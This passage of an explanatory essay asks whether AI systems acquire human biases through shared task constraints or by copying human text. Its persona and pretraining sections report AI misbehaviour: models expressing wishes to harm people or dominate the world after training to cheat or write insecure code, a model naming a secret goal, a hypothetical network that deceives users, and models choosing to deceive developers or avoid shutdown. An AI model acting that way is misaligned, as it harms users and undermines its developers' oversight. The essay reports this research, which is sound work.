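expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

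This applies Griffiths's trade-off between good moves and long searches to thinking in general. Thinking longer about one decision leaves less attention for the next. Working out the best balance for every decision would itself take effort. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that people don't have to, because evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved the problem already.

Anchoring is a good example. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had shown a high number. One explanation is that they started from that number, adjusted it in small steps and stopped before they reached their best estimate.

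Stopping early can be sensible. Suppose the right answer is 40 and the wheel shows 72, so the starting error is 32. Each adjustment halves the error on average and costs 3 points of effort, and each unit of remaining error costs 1 point:

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Cost of effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

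It is best to stop after three adjustments, with an estimate of about 44. If the wheel had shown 8, the same policy would have given about 36. (The person can't notice the halving and jump straight to 40, because individual adjustments are noisy and some go the wrong way.)

If this is right, people should adjust further when delays are penalized less or errors are penalized more. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, whether people came up with the starting number themselves or were given it. But by the same reasoning, some machines should hardly anchor at all. A machine that loses 0.03 points per adjustment instead of 3 should make ten adjustments and end up within about 0.03 of the right answer.

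Resource-rational analysis is flexible, which makes it easy to fit to a bias that is already known. When a model's predictions fail, researchers may revise their assumptions about what the mind can do and try again. Lieder and Griffiths present it as a method for building models and think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Some evidence suggests that people fall short, since those judging which way a set of dots is moving gather more information than would maximise their rewards over time. Artificial systems allow a stricter test, because researchers can fix the constraints first and then see which biases develop.

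### Learning to avoid risk

Many people would rather have £50 than a coin toss for £100. Economists usually explain this by saying the second £50 is worth less to people than the first. Bumblebees also avoid risk. In one experiment, they made about 85 per cent of their visits to flowers that always held 2 microlitres of nectar, rather than to flowers that held 6 microlitres a third of the time and were otherwise empty.

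In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) evolved simulated bees for which every drop of nectar was worth the same. Each bee was a small neural network that landed on blue or yellow flowers 100 times in its life. Its genes determined its connections and how it learned, and bees that gathered more nectar were more likely to reproduce. The two colours swapped rewards partway through each life, so a bee couldn't do well by relying on an inborn colour preference. After 500 generations, five of the ten runs had produced bees that learned from rewards.

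Niv and colleagues then gave these bees a choice between flowers that always held 0.5 microlitres and flowers that held 1 microlitre half the time. The average was the same, but the bees consistently preferred the constant flowers. This could have been because the constant flowers had also been the richer ones during evolution. To rule that out, the researchers evolved new bees with two kinds of constant flower, one holding 0.8 microlitres and the other 0.3. These bees also avoided variable flowers, although neither they nor their ancestors had encountered one before.

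The cause is the way the bees learned. In simplified form, after each visit a bee updated what it expected from that colour:

new estimate = old estimate + η(reward − old estimate).

The learning rate η evolved to about 0.8, which suits a world where rewards change suddenly. If a bee expects 0.5 from both colours and finds a variable flower empty, its estimate for that colour falls to 0.5 + 0.8 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.1. It now prefers the constant flowers, so it rarely visits the variable ones or discovers that half are full. If the first variable flower is full instead, the estimate rises to 0.9 and the bee comes back, but the next empty flower cuts the estimate to 0.18.

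Niv and colleagues proved that a simple learner of this kind, choosing between a constant and a variable option with the same average, prefers the constant one at any learning rate above zero. The preference gets stronger as the learning rate rises. The proof requires only fairly mild assumptions about how the learner chooses.

*Learning from adaptive samples*, the abstract of a talk on risk taking, describes how learners keep trying options they overrate, and so discover their mistake, but avoid options they underrate. Denrell (2007), in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking*, showed that even a risk-neutral decision maker with an optimal learning policy can come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff and a symmetric spread.

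The effect can reverse. Suppose a sure option pays 10, and a gamble pays 11 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise, which also averages 10. Someone who tries the gamble three times has a 73 per cent chance of seeing only 11s, and may well prefer it. Denrell's model likewise predicts that risk seeking can emerge when bad outcomes are rare but large. It also predicts that learners will take more risks if they can see what the option they rejected would have paid.

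Niv and colleagues based their network on an earlier model of a honeybee neuron, but the same bias also appears in *ε-greedy*, an algorithm that isn't based on bees. It usually picks the action with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) shows that, under a wide range of conditions, the probability that ε-greedy chooses the less variable of two equally good actions approaches one. For a while, it may even favor the less variable action when the riskier one is better.

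Haupt and Narayanan also show how to remove the bias. An engineer can give more weight to results from actions the algorithm was unlikely to choose, or start it with optimistic estimates of actions it has rarely tried. Risk aversion is therefore a common by-product of learning from one's own choices, but the task doesn't require it. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a network trained on many such choices was slightly risk-averse even with its risk setting at neutral. Changing the setting made other networks risk-seeking.

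This explanation covers only part of human risk aversion. People also turn down gambles when they are told the exact odds, so there is no unlucky sample to mislead them. They also tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, and to do the opposite for losses. *Risk attitudes in a changing environment* uses an evolutionary model to suggest that this fourfold pattern may be adaptive where good and bad conditions tend to last, because current options then help predict later ones. An AI system would have the same reason for the pattern only if conditions in its training environment also tended to last.

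Like people and some other animals, the simulated bees showed *probability matching*. When one colour paid off 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, they chose the better colour roughly twice as often as the other. With fixed odds, this earns a reward on about 67 per cent of visits, compared with 80 per cent for always choosing the better colour. The bees' matching came from the same fast learning as their risk aversion. It could not have come from competition for food, which is how biologists had explained matching in animals, because these bees evolved and foraged alone. Lieder and Griffiths discuss a different explanation for people, that they base each decision on only a few mental simulations, so the bias may have different causes in people and in networks.

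### Rediscovering rules of thumb

Suppose you are choosing between two films. The first has a better rating, which is usually your best guide. The second has a director you know and has won an Oscar. If you use a *one-reason* heuristic, you go by the rating alone and pick the first film. With *equal weighting*, you count the points in favour of each and pick the second, by two to one.

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, tested whether a model would discover such rules without having them built in. They used *meta-learning*, in which a system practises on many related problems until it gets good at learning new ones. The model had to make accurate choices while economising on computation. What it learned depended on what it knew beforehand:

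- If it knew how the attributes ranked in importance, but not their exact weights, it decided by the top attribute alone.
- If it knew only that every attribute counted in an option's favour, it weighted them all equally.
- If it knew neither, it learned a separate weight for each attribute.

In three experiments, most people also used the simple rules in the situations where the model predicted they would. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people use heuristics.

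The model is less independent of psychology than the ε-greedy algorithm, since Binz and colleagues designed it to explain human decisions. Limited computation may not be the only reason simple rules work. They also have few or no weights to estimate, so scarce or noisy data mislead them less easily. On real-world problems, one-reason rules have sometimes predicted new cases better than more complex methods. A system with millions of relevant examples can estimate the weights well, so there is less reason for it to ignore any attribute. We should therefore expect an AI system to share these heuristics when it faces an unfamiliar choice with little time and data, as people often do, and not simply because it chooses between options with several attributes.

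### Remembering the beginning and the end

People who hear a list of words tend to remember the first few (the *primacy* effect) and the last few (the *recency* effect) better than those in the middle. Language models have a similar weakness, called "lost in the middle", when they answer questions about long documents. These models may have picked it up from the human text they learned from, so Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained networks from random starting weights on lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and a small version of Llama, all transformers.

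In *free recall*, a network had to reproduce the whole list in any order. All three networks did this almost perfectly, but they tended to start at the beginning and work forward, as people do. In *running span*, a network had to reproduce only the last one to seven items, and it was better at recalling items nearer the end. When Salvatore and colleagues trained networks on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models remembered the beginning and end of the list best. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but it now started from either end of the list.

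The recency effect follows almost directly from the task. If each length from one to seven is equally likely, the network has to recall the last item every time during training, the fourth from last four times in seven, the seventh from last one time in seven, and never anything earlier. A network that has learned what to recall will therefore show recency. The result is still relevant to people, because the human environment has a similar bias. Salvatore and colleagues cite evidence that human forgetting follows the rate at which older information comes up again in news articles, emails and social media posts.

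The task explains primacy less easily, since every item counts equally in free recall. To test the role of architecture, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other networks on free recall. A recurrent network, which processes the list in order, showed strong primacy. T5, a transformer that reads the list in both directions before answering, was about equally likely to start recall at any point in the list. This shows that the task alone doesn't produce primacy. It doesn't isolate the cause, because T5 differs from the other networks in more than its reading direction.

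Further evidence comes from *attention sinks*. Many transformers direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, even if it carries little meaning. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers that did this most strongly, free recall got worse, especially for the first item, while running span did not change significantly. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their advantage at the two ends of the list. The intervention was crude and also harmed recall of the rest of the list. But disrupting attention to other positions caused only local damage, so the first token seems to have a special role.

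So in these networks recency comes mainly from the training task, and primacy comes from the task combined with one-way processing. People also hear a list one word at a time, and a theoretical analysis of human memory found that starting from the beginning is a good strategy when every item matters. People and most language models may therefore share the constraint of one-way processing. The mechanism is probably different, because attention sinks are a feature of transformers. Capacity also matters, since the largest network still recalled items in a humanlike order but forgot almost nothing.

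### Human and unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero

Self-taught systems can also develop human concepts. AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for human chess concepts in the network using *probes*, simple statistical models that predict a feature of the position, such as whether a king is in danger, from the network's activity. If a probe succeeds, the activity contains that information. The paper found evidence for many human concepts and traced when they appeared in training and in which layers.

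Chess is a good case for independent convergence, because its rules make some concepts useful to any strong player. A player who ignores the value of pieces, for example, will lose to one who doesn't. But a probe can recover information that a network never uses, just as Schøyen and colleagues' network had grid units that it hardly needed for navigation. And researchers who search only for human concepts can't find out how much else a network represents.

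Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts without starting from a human list. They kept the concepts that were absent from human games and that they could teach to another AI system. Four of the world's top grandmasters then learned to understand and apply these concepts by studying positions that illustrated them. People could therefore learn the concepts, but centuries of human chess had not led to them. Humans and AlphaZero had each solved enough of the same problem to share many concepts, but had explored only part of what the game allows.

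Schut and colleagues attribute some of the differences to the players' aims. AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions accurately on the assumption that both sides play perfectly, but a person may prefer an objectively weaker move because it will trouble a tired opponent. So players with different aims can form different concepts, even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

### Which biases should transfer?

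Each of these human tendencies has an explanation that could apply to an AI system, but under conditions that developers can often change:

| Human tendency | Proposed shared cause | When an AI system should lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Further adjustment costs more than it gains | Computation is very cheap |
| Avoiding options that once went badly | Learners stop sampling them | Training corrects for uneven sampling |
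| Probability matching | Fast learning from recent rewards | It averages over many rewards |
| One-reason and equal-weighting rules | Little computation and partial knowledge | It has ample data and computation |
| Recency in memory | Recent information is needed more often | Training asks for all positions equally |
| Primacy in memory | The whole list matters, and it arrives in order | It reads in both directions |

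The case that shared task constraints produce a human bias is strongest for avoiding options that once went badly, because the effect appears in very different learners and is supported by a mathematical proof. Shared constraints could also plausibly explain anchoring, but the experiments supporting that explanation used people. There is no such explanation for gathering too much information about moving dots, because a system that made the best use of its time would stop sooner. Sampling errors can't explain aversion to gambles with known odds, and the proposed evolutionary explanation depends on features of the environment that AI training may not have.

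A shared bias also doesn't imply a shared motive. Selection favoured Niv and colleagues' simulated bees only for the amount of nectar they gathered, and their networks registered nectar in direct proportion to its amount, so their avoidance of variable flowers doesn't show that they valued safety. They would have had much less reason to avoid those flowers if they could have seen how much nectar was in the ones they passed over.

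## Are language models humanlike because they copy human text?

The simulated bees and AlphaZero had no people to copy, but language models learn from human text. A chatbot's human traits could therefore come from copying or from independent convergence, and the two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Copying | Independent convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Which human traits appear? | Any that show up in the text, including useless ones | Those that help with the task under the system's constraints |
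| What if the training text changes? | The traits change with it | The traits stay if the task stays the same |
| What if the model plays another character? | The traits change with the character | The traits stay |

Spelling is a plain case of copying. A model trained on British text writes "colour" and one trained on American text writes "color", though neither spelling solves a problem better. Primacy, the tendency to recall the first items in a list especially well, looks more like convergence, since Salvatore and colleagues found it in networks trained only on random lists of nouns.

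Copying and shared task constraints can also act together, because predicting text may require modelling whatever produced it. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model has to multiply. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, it has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Copying then gives the model a problem that people also face, and the model may converge on the human solution or find a different one. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku explains how it added two numbers, it describes carrying the 1, but it adds them in another way. A model can also predict the mistakes of a forgetful author without being forgetful.

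### The persona selection model

The most developed account of how copying could give an AI system a humanlike psychology is *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who credit the idea to earlier writers. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional characters and the AIs of science fiction. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but that it is sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one does to characters in a story.

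One can think of the selection as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character).

Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 9 per cent to a careless one and 1 per cent to a malicious one. Its trainers then reward code with a hidden security hole. If the careful programmer would write such code 0.1 per cent of the time, the careless one 10 per cent and the malicious one 50 per cent, the new probabilities are about 6, 60 and 34 per cent. The Assistant is now much more likely to be malicious, including in conversations unrelated to code.

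Real models do something similar, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. After training on insecure code, some models expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, describes the same effect in Claude, which began to express a desire for world domination after Anthropic trained it to cheat on coding tasks. The effect goes away if the user explicitly asks for insecure code. All three programmers would then write it, so the code is no longer evidence about which of them the Assistant is.

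This explanation is easier to give after seeing the result than before. If the model assigned careless programmers a thousand times the probability of malicious ones, the same reasoning would predict a sloppy Assistant with no particular ill will, and nobody has measured these probabilities. Another experiment gives stronger evidence that models imitate human authors. Researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and its answers then gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 1880s. Nothing about the task of naming birds requires an outdated count of states, but a nineteenth-century author would have used both.

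The behavioural evidence includes other traits that are of no use to an AI system. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it filled in making paperclips, a stock goal in discussions of dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. These traits are strong evidence of copying, because constraints that humans and AI systems share can't explain them. The paperclip example also shows that a model can copy from human writing a trait that humans don't have.

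Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4o that found a pattern of activity associated with quotations from morally dubious characters. Training that caused emergent misalignment strengthened this pattern, and researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by adjusting it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activity as it played many characters. The main direction along which this activity varied reflected how close each character was to the default Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotional content is as easy to detect in models before post-training as after.

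Post-training does add something, however. Marks and colleagues mention a comparison in which just under 1 per cent of the features were new, though they warn that features learned from scratch may be harder for researchers to interpret and so to notice. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating a text themselves, but pretrained models can't. Selecting a character doesn't seem enough to produce this ability.

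The evidence is also mixed for the prediction that traits change with the character. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested it on Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Giving models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details made almost no difference to how well they predicted what that participant did, even in experiments on child development, where age matters. Models can clearly imitate a type of person, but that ability is weak evidence that they can reproduce a particular person's psychology.

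### Is the Assistant all there is?

If the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI system does, human psychology could be a good guide to the system even without shared constraints. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the traits explain everything, and describe several possibilities. In the "operating system" view, the network only runs a simulation, and only the characters in it have goals. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, the network has its own alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask.

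The "router" view is in between. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system misleads its users although neither character lies, so studying the characters' psychology would reveal no dishonesty.

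One experiment casts doubt on the simplest version of the operating system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to decide which task to give it: heads for a probability puzzle, which the model likes, or tails for a program for poisoning a city's water, which it dislikes. The text stopped just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, although it was writing the user's words and a coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Across many such texts, the model before post-training was typically close to 50 per cent. Perhaps the network has acquired preferences of its own, or perhaps the Assistant's traits affect the other characters the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles the matter.

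Language models also make mistakes that people don't, such as calling 9.11 larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the network, just as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. That may be right, but the persona theory is hard to refute if humanlike behaviour counts as evidence for a persona and inhuman behaviour counts as a poor performance of one.

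### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigates at which stage of training cognitive biases arise. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. Each set had originally been used to fine-tune one of the models. They trained each combination of model and set three times with different random seeds, producing 12 fine-tuned models.

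They then measured 32 biases. For anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74 per cent. The normalised difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1, with positive scores for the human bias and negative ones for its opposite. Each model thus had a list of 32 scores, and the question was whether the lists were more alike among models with the same pretraining or among models with the same fine-tuning data. A standard measure of this is the silhouette score. For each model it is

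(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the average distance to models in the same group and *b* the average distance to models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the grouping explains almost nothing.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
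| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Pretraining therefore mattered more than fine-tuning, and only the grouping by pretraining was statistically significant. Even those groups overlapped a great deal, and models with different pretraining were only about 12 per cent further apart than models with the same pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned their models with a method that trains relatively few weights, which might have made pretraining look more important, but they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full.

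This doesn't by itself show that the biases came from human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text. T5 reads in both directions, which could explain why it showed no primacy in Salvatore and colleagues' experiment, and architecture might affect other biases too. A bias that arose during pretraining without being copied from human text would also follow the pretrained model. The biases also weren't always humanlike. After its original fine-tuning, T5 tended to accept valid arguments more readily if it found their conclusions believable, as people do (a score of 0.50), while OLMo tended to do the opposite (−0.32). Both had scored close to zero before fine-tuning, so pretraining seems to have determined which biases fine-tuning would bring out.

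Some biases may come more from post-training than from copying human text. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested biases in which a hint in the prompt, such as an answer the user suggests, sways the model. Pretrained models almost never followed the hints. People flatter one another too, but a chatbot could flatter users because it was rewarded for pleasing them. If so, similar rewards would be having similar effects on people and chatbots.

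### Changing the pretraining text

A cleaner test is to keep the architecture and the task the same and change only the text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four models of 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI. For the remaining two, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behave either badly or well. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of situations, one of which might involve deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training:

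| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The training task was the same for all four models, so these differences are what we would expect if models copy their training text. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are hard to interpret, but 9 per cent is far below chance. Much of the difference remained after identical post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model with ordinary text. The bad examples had no such lasting effect, and the model that had read them behaved better after post-training than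 the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning with a reward for solving problems, which is now a large part of how developers train models.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a character into the training text by inserting short first-person reflections, based on a list of principles, into about 10 per cent of the documents. When these appeared throughout pretraining, the finished model ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas, whereas models without them ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding the same reflections only at the end of pretraining didn't change the ranking. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their effect from the last 10 per cent of pretraining, so it isn't clear how early a trait has to appear in training for a model to copy it. In Minder and colleagues'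 experiments, the advantage of starting early increased with scale. It also depended on post-training that connected the Assistant to the character in the text, as the persona selection model would predict.

### Does reinforcement learning weaken copied traits?

A language model can copy a trait from human text even if no shared task constraint would produce it. Someone who knows the training text can therefore predict the trait even where the argument from shared task constraints fails. But since the task didn't produce the trait, nothing about the task maintains it. If developers rely less on human text and more on rewards for correct answers, copied traits might fade, while traits that the task favours should stay or grow stronger.

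A simple model of reinforcement learning suggests which copied traits are at risk. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. With the usual form of this penalty, the best policy changes the odds between two answers as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the answers and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model writes "our ancestors" three times as often as "human ancestors". If both earn the same reward, the odds stay at 3 to 1 however long training lasts. Suppose it also gives an anchored estimate three times as often as an accurate one, and the accurate one earns 1 point more. With β at 0.25, the odds fall to 3 × exp(−4), or about 1 to 18. Copied traits should therefore survive where they don't affect the reward and disappear where they are costly. Even without an explicit penalty, reinforcement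 learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, according to research that *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reviews.

The evidence from 2026 fits this only roughly. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), Vo, Dang and colleagues followed arbitrary preferences through the training of Olmo-3-7B. When they asked a fine-tuned version for a random popular butterfly, it named the monarch every time, and it still chose the monarch 93 per cent of the time in other contexts, such as picking a picture for an invitation. When asked for a random number, it answered "42" 73 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent of the time in other contexts. The model had preferences that persisted across contexts, like the one for monarchs, on 9.8 per cent of 4,442 questions after pretraining and on 12.6 per cent after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Preferences that depended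 on the wording rose from 8 to 38.9 per cent. So reinforcement learning didn't remove arbitrary preferences in general, though the totals don't show how many individual preferences survived, and Vo and colleagues didn't check whether people share them.

Post-training seems to weaken human patterns of choice in language models. Binz and colleagues measured how much probability models gave to what people did in the Psych-201 experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their pretrained versions in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, which are trained to solve problems step by step. The drop was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Among instruction-following models from the Qwen family, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the pretrained models got better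 at predicting people. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models capture human biases and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

These effects are small, and the study doesn't separate reinforcement learning from the rest of post-training. Post-training also doesn't always make models less humanlike. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people's behavior 0.28 standard deviations better than its pretrained version did. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares models before and after post-training on how well they predict human choices in games. In one pair, post-training reduced the correlation with human choices from 0.37 to −0.06 in bargaining, but raised it from 0.08 to 0.25 in persuasion.

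Some biases persist even when they lead to wrong answers. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes an earlier test of eight biases in which two reasoning models resisted framing (being swayed by how a choice is worded) better than other models, but showed no comparable improvement on the other seven. One possible reason is that developers mostly reward correct answers in mathematics and programming, where many of these biases never affect the score. Rewards can also pass on traits copied from human text. Developers often score a language model's output with a *reward model*, a network trained on people's preferences between answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that these networks keep some of the values of the language models they are built from, though more preference data reduces the effect.

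Marks and colleagues are uncertain whether the persona selection model will still apply as post-training grows. Networks like AlphaZero can learn to pursue goals without a persona, and much more post-training would give language models more opportunity to do the same. But the theory didn't seem to them to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, and they find it plausible that it will stay as useful. Critics doubt that it applies to models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a forum essay, argues that reasoning models succeed by doing something other than simulating a character, though it concedes that Claude has kept a fairly similar persona. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* points out that with enough reinforcement learning, a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to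 read. Copying is a poor explanation for this, because no character in the training text reasons that way.

Reinforcement learning might also produce new resemblances to humans. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) studied problems that require finding the best explanation for something. Reasoning models put more effort into the problems that took people more effort, and made similar errors. Letting the models explore several lines of reasoning made the match in effort closer in all three models tested. Convergence predicts this if some problems require more search. But the models had also been trained on a great deal of human reasoning, and could have learned from it which problems call for long answers. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same reinforcement learning to models with different pretraining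 text, as Tice and colleagues did with other kinds of post-training, and checking whether the same pattern of effort appears in all of them.

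## Would any agent with limited resources need something like emotions?

Copying human text is enough to explain why language models write about fear and delight. But long before language models existed, several theorists argued that any agent with many goals and limited resources would need something that does the job of emotions. If they were right, AI systems should develop such states even without learning from human text.

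The argument is about what emotions do, and it leaves open whether anyone feels them. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* distinguishes two senses of "memory". A laptop has a memory because it stores information and retrieves it later, but nobody concludes that it experiences remembering.

### Interrupting a busy mind

In the 1960s, programs that simulated human thinking usually pursued a single goal. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, asked how such a program could serve many needs at once, as people do. Simon assumed that the brain does only a few things at a time. A processor with this limit can queue its needs if each one arises well before it becomes critical. It also needs rules for leaving a task, such as stopping when the result is good enough or when time runs out. But a queue fails in an emergency. A cook whose pan is on fire,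 for example, shouldn't finish chopping before dealing with it.

Simon concluded that the system needs a process that keeps checking for urgent needs during the main task and can suspend that task. He identified much emotional behaviour with these interruptions, which a loud noise, hunger or a worrying memory can trigger. On this theory, people should become less emotional about a situation as they learn to handle it. Someone learning to cycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a practised cyclist can talk and ride calmly. The theory doesn't cover every emotion, and Simon thought it probably couldn't explain intense responses to music.

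In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) applied similar reasoning to machines. They describe emotions as disturbances that arise when motives interact, as when the violation of one motive disrupts activity that serves another. In a later summary, *Emotions*, Sloman (1990) stressed that the mechanisms an agent needs for managing its motives produce emotional states only incidentally. If Sloman is right, premise 1 of the argument from shared task constraints, that the human trait solves a problem, holds for managing motives but not for emotions, which are a side effect. AI systems might still share them, but only if they manage their motives in a similar way.

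An interruption is over quickly, whereas fear and sadness can last. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, therefore gave emotions a second job, which is to keep the new priority in place until the agent has dealt with it or given it up. They pictured the mind as many partly independent processors that communicate in two ways. Some signals have content, such as the information that a door has opened. Others have none. Like hormones, they spread everywhere and put the whole system into a particular mode. If you are watching television alone and hear a door open, such a signal interrupts you and then keeps you alert for a while. Oatley and Johnson-Laird proposed five basic modes, each of which begins at a certain point in a plan:

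| Emotion | What has happened | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | It is achieving its subgoals | Continues, with small changes |
| Sadness | A major plan has failed | Does nothing, or looks for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens its survival | Stops, watches and perhaps escapes |
| Anger | Something is blocking its plan | Tries harder or attacks |
| Disgust | Something tastes bad | Rejects it or withdraws |

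A mode leaves an animal more options than a reflex does, since a frightened animal can freeze or flee. But it narrows them enough that the animal doesn't have to reason through a crisis.

The three theories require somewhat different agents:

| Role of emotion | What the agent must be like |
|---|---|
| Interruption | It attends to little at a time and has several needs, some of them urgent and unpredictable |
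| By-product of managing motives | It has limited resources and many changing motives in a complex, largely unpredictable world |
| Setting and keeping priorities | It has many partly independent processors, several goals and too little time or knowledge to plan everything |

A chatbot that answers one question at a time hardly fits any of these descriptions. An agent that runs a business for weeks fits them better, because a supplier may go bankrupt while the agent is writing to a customer. Developers could still remove some of the pressure by running a second copy of the model to watch for emergencies. Simon would answer that parallel processes need coordinating, and the coordinator has to work serially. That argument is most convincing for a robot, which can't move in two directions at once.

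Even where the conditions hold, the prediction is loose enough to cover systems that nobody would describe as having emotions. An ordinary computer, for example, suspends a program when someone presses a key. Predicting that the interruption lasts and changes how the agent handles unrelated matters would be more informative, but less certain.

### Mood as a running average of surprises

More recent work models lasting emotional states mathematically. In reinforcement learning, a *prediction error* is the reward an agent receives minus the reward it expected, which some dopamine neurons also seem to signal. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood sums up recent prediction errors. They cite an experiment in which people's happiness during a gambling game depended on whether they were doing better than expected, rather than on how much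 they had won. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result.

Such a mood could help an animal that eats fruit. After heavy rain, every tree in a wood may bear more fruit, so an animal that updates its expectations one tree at a time learns slowly. If good surprises put it in a good mood, and a good mood makes each new harvest seem bigger, its expectations will rise faster.

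One version of the model, set out in *Navigating Uncertainty*, uses two equations:

perceived reward = *r* × γ*ᵐ*

new *m* = tanh(*m* + η(*r* − *Q* − *m*))

Here *r* is the actual reward, *Q* is the expected reward and *m* is the mood, which the tanh function keeps between −1 and 1. The constant η sets how fast mood changes. If γ is above 1, good moods make rewards seem larger and bad moods make them seem smaller.

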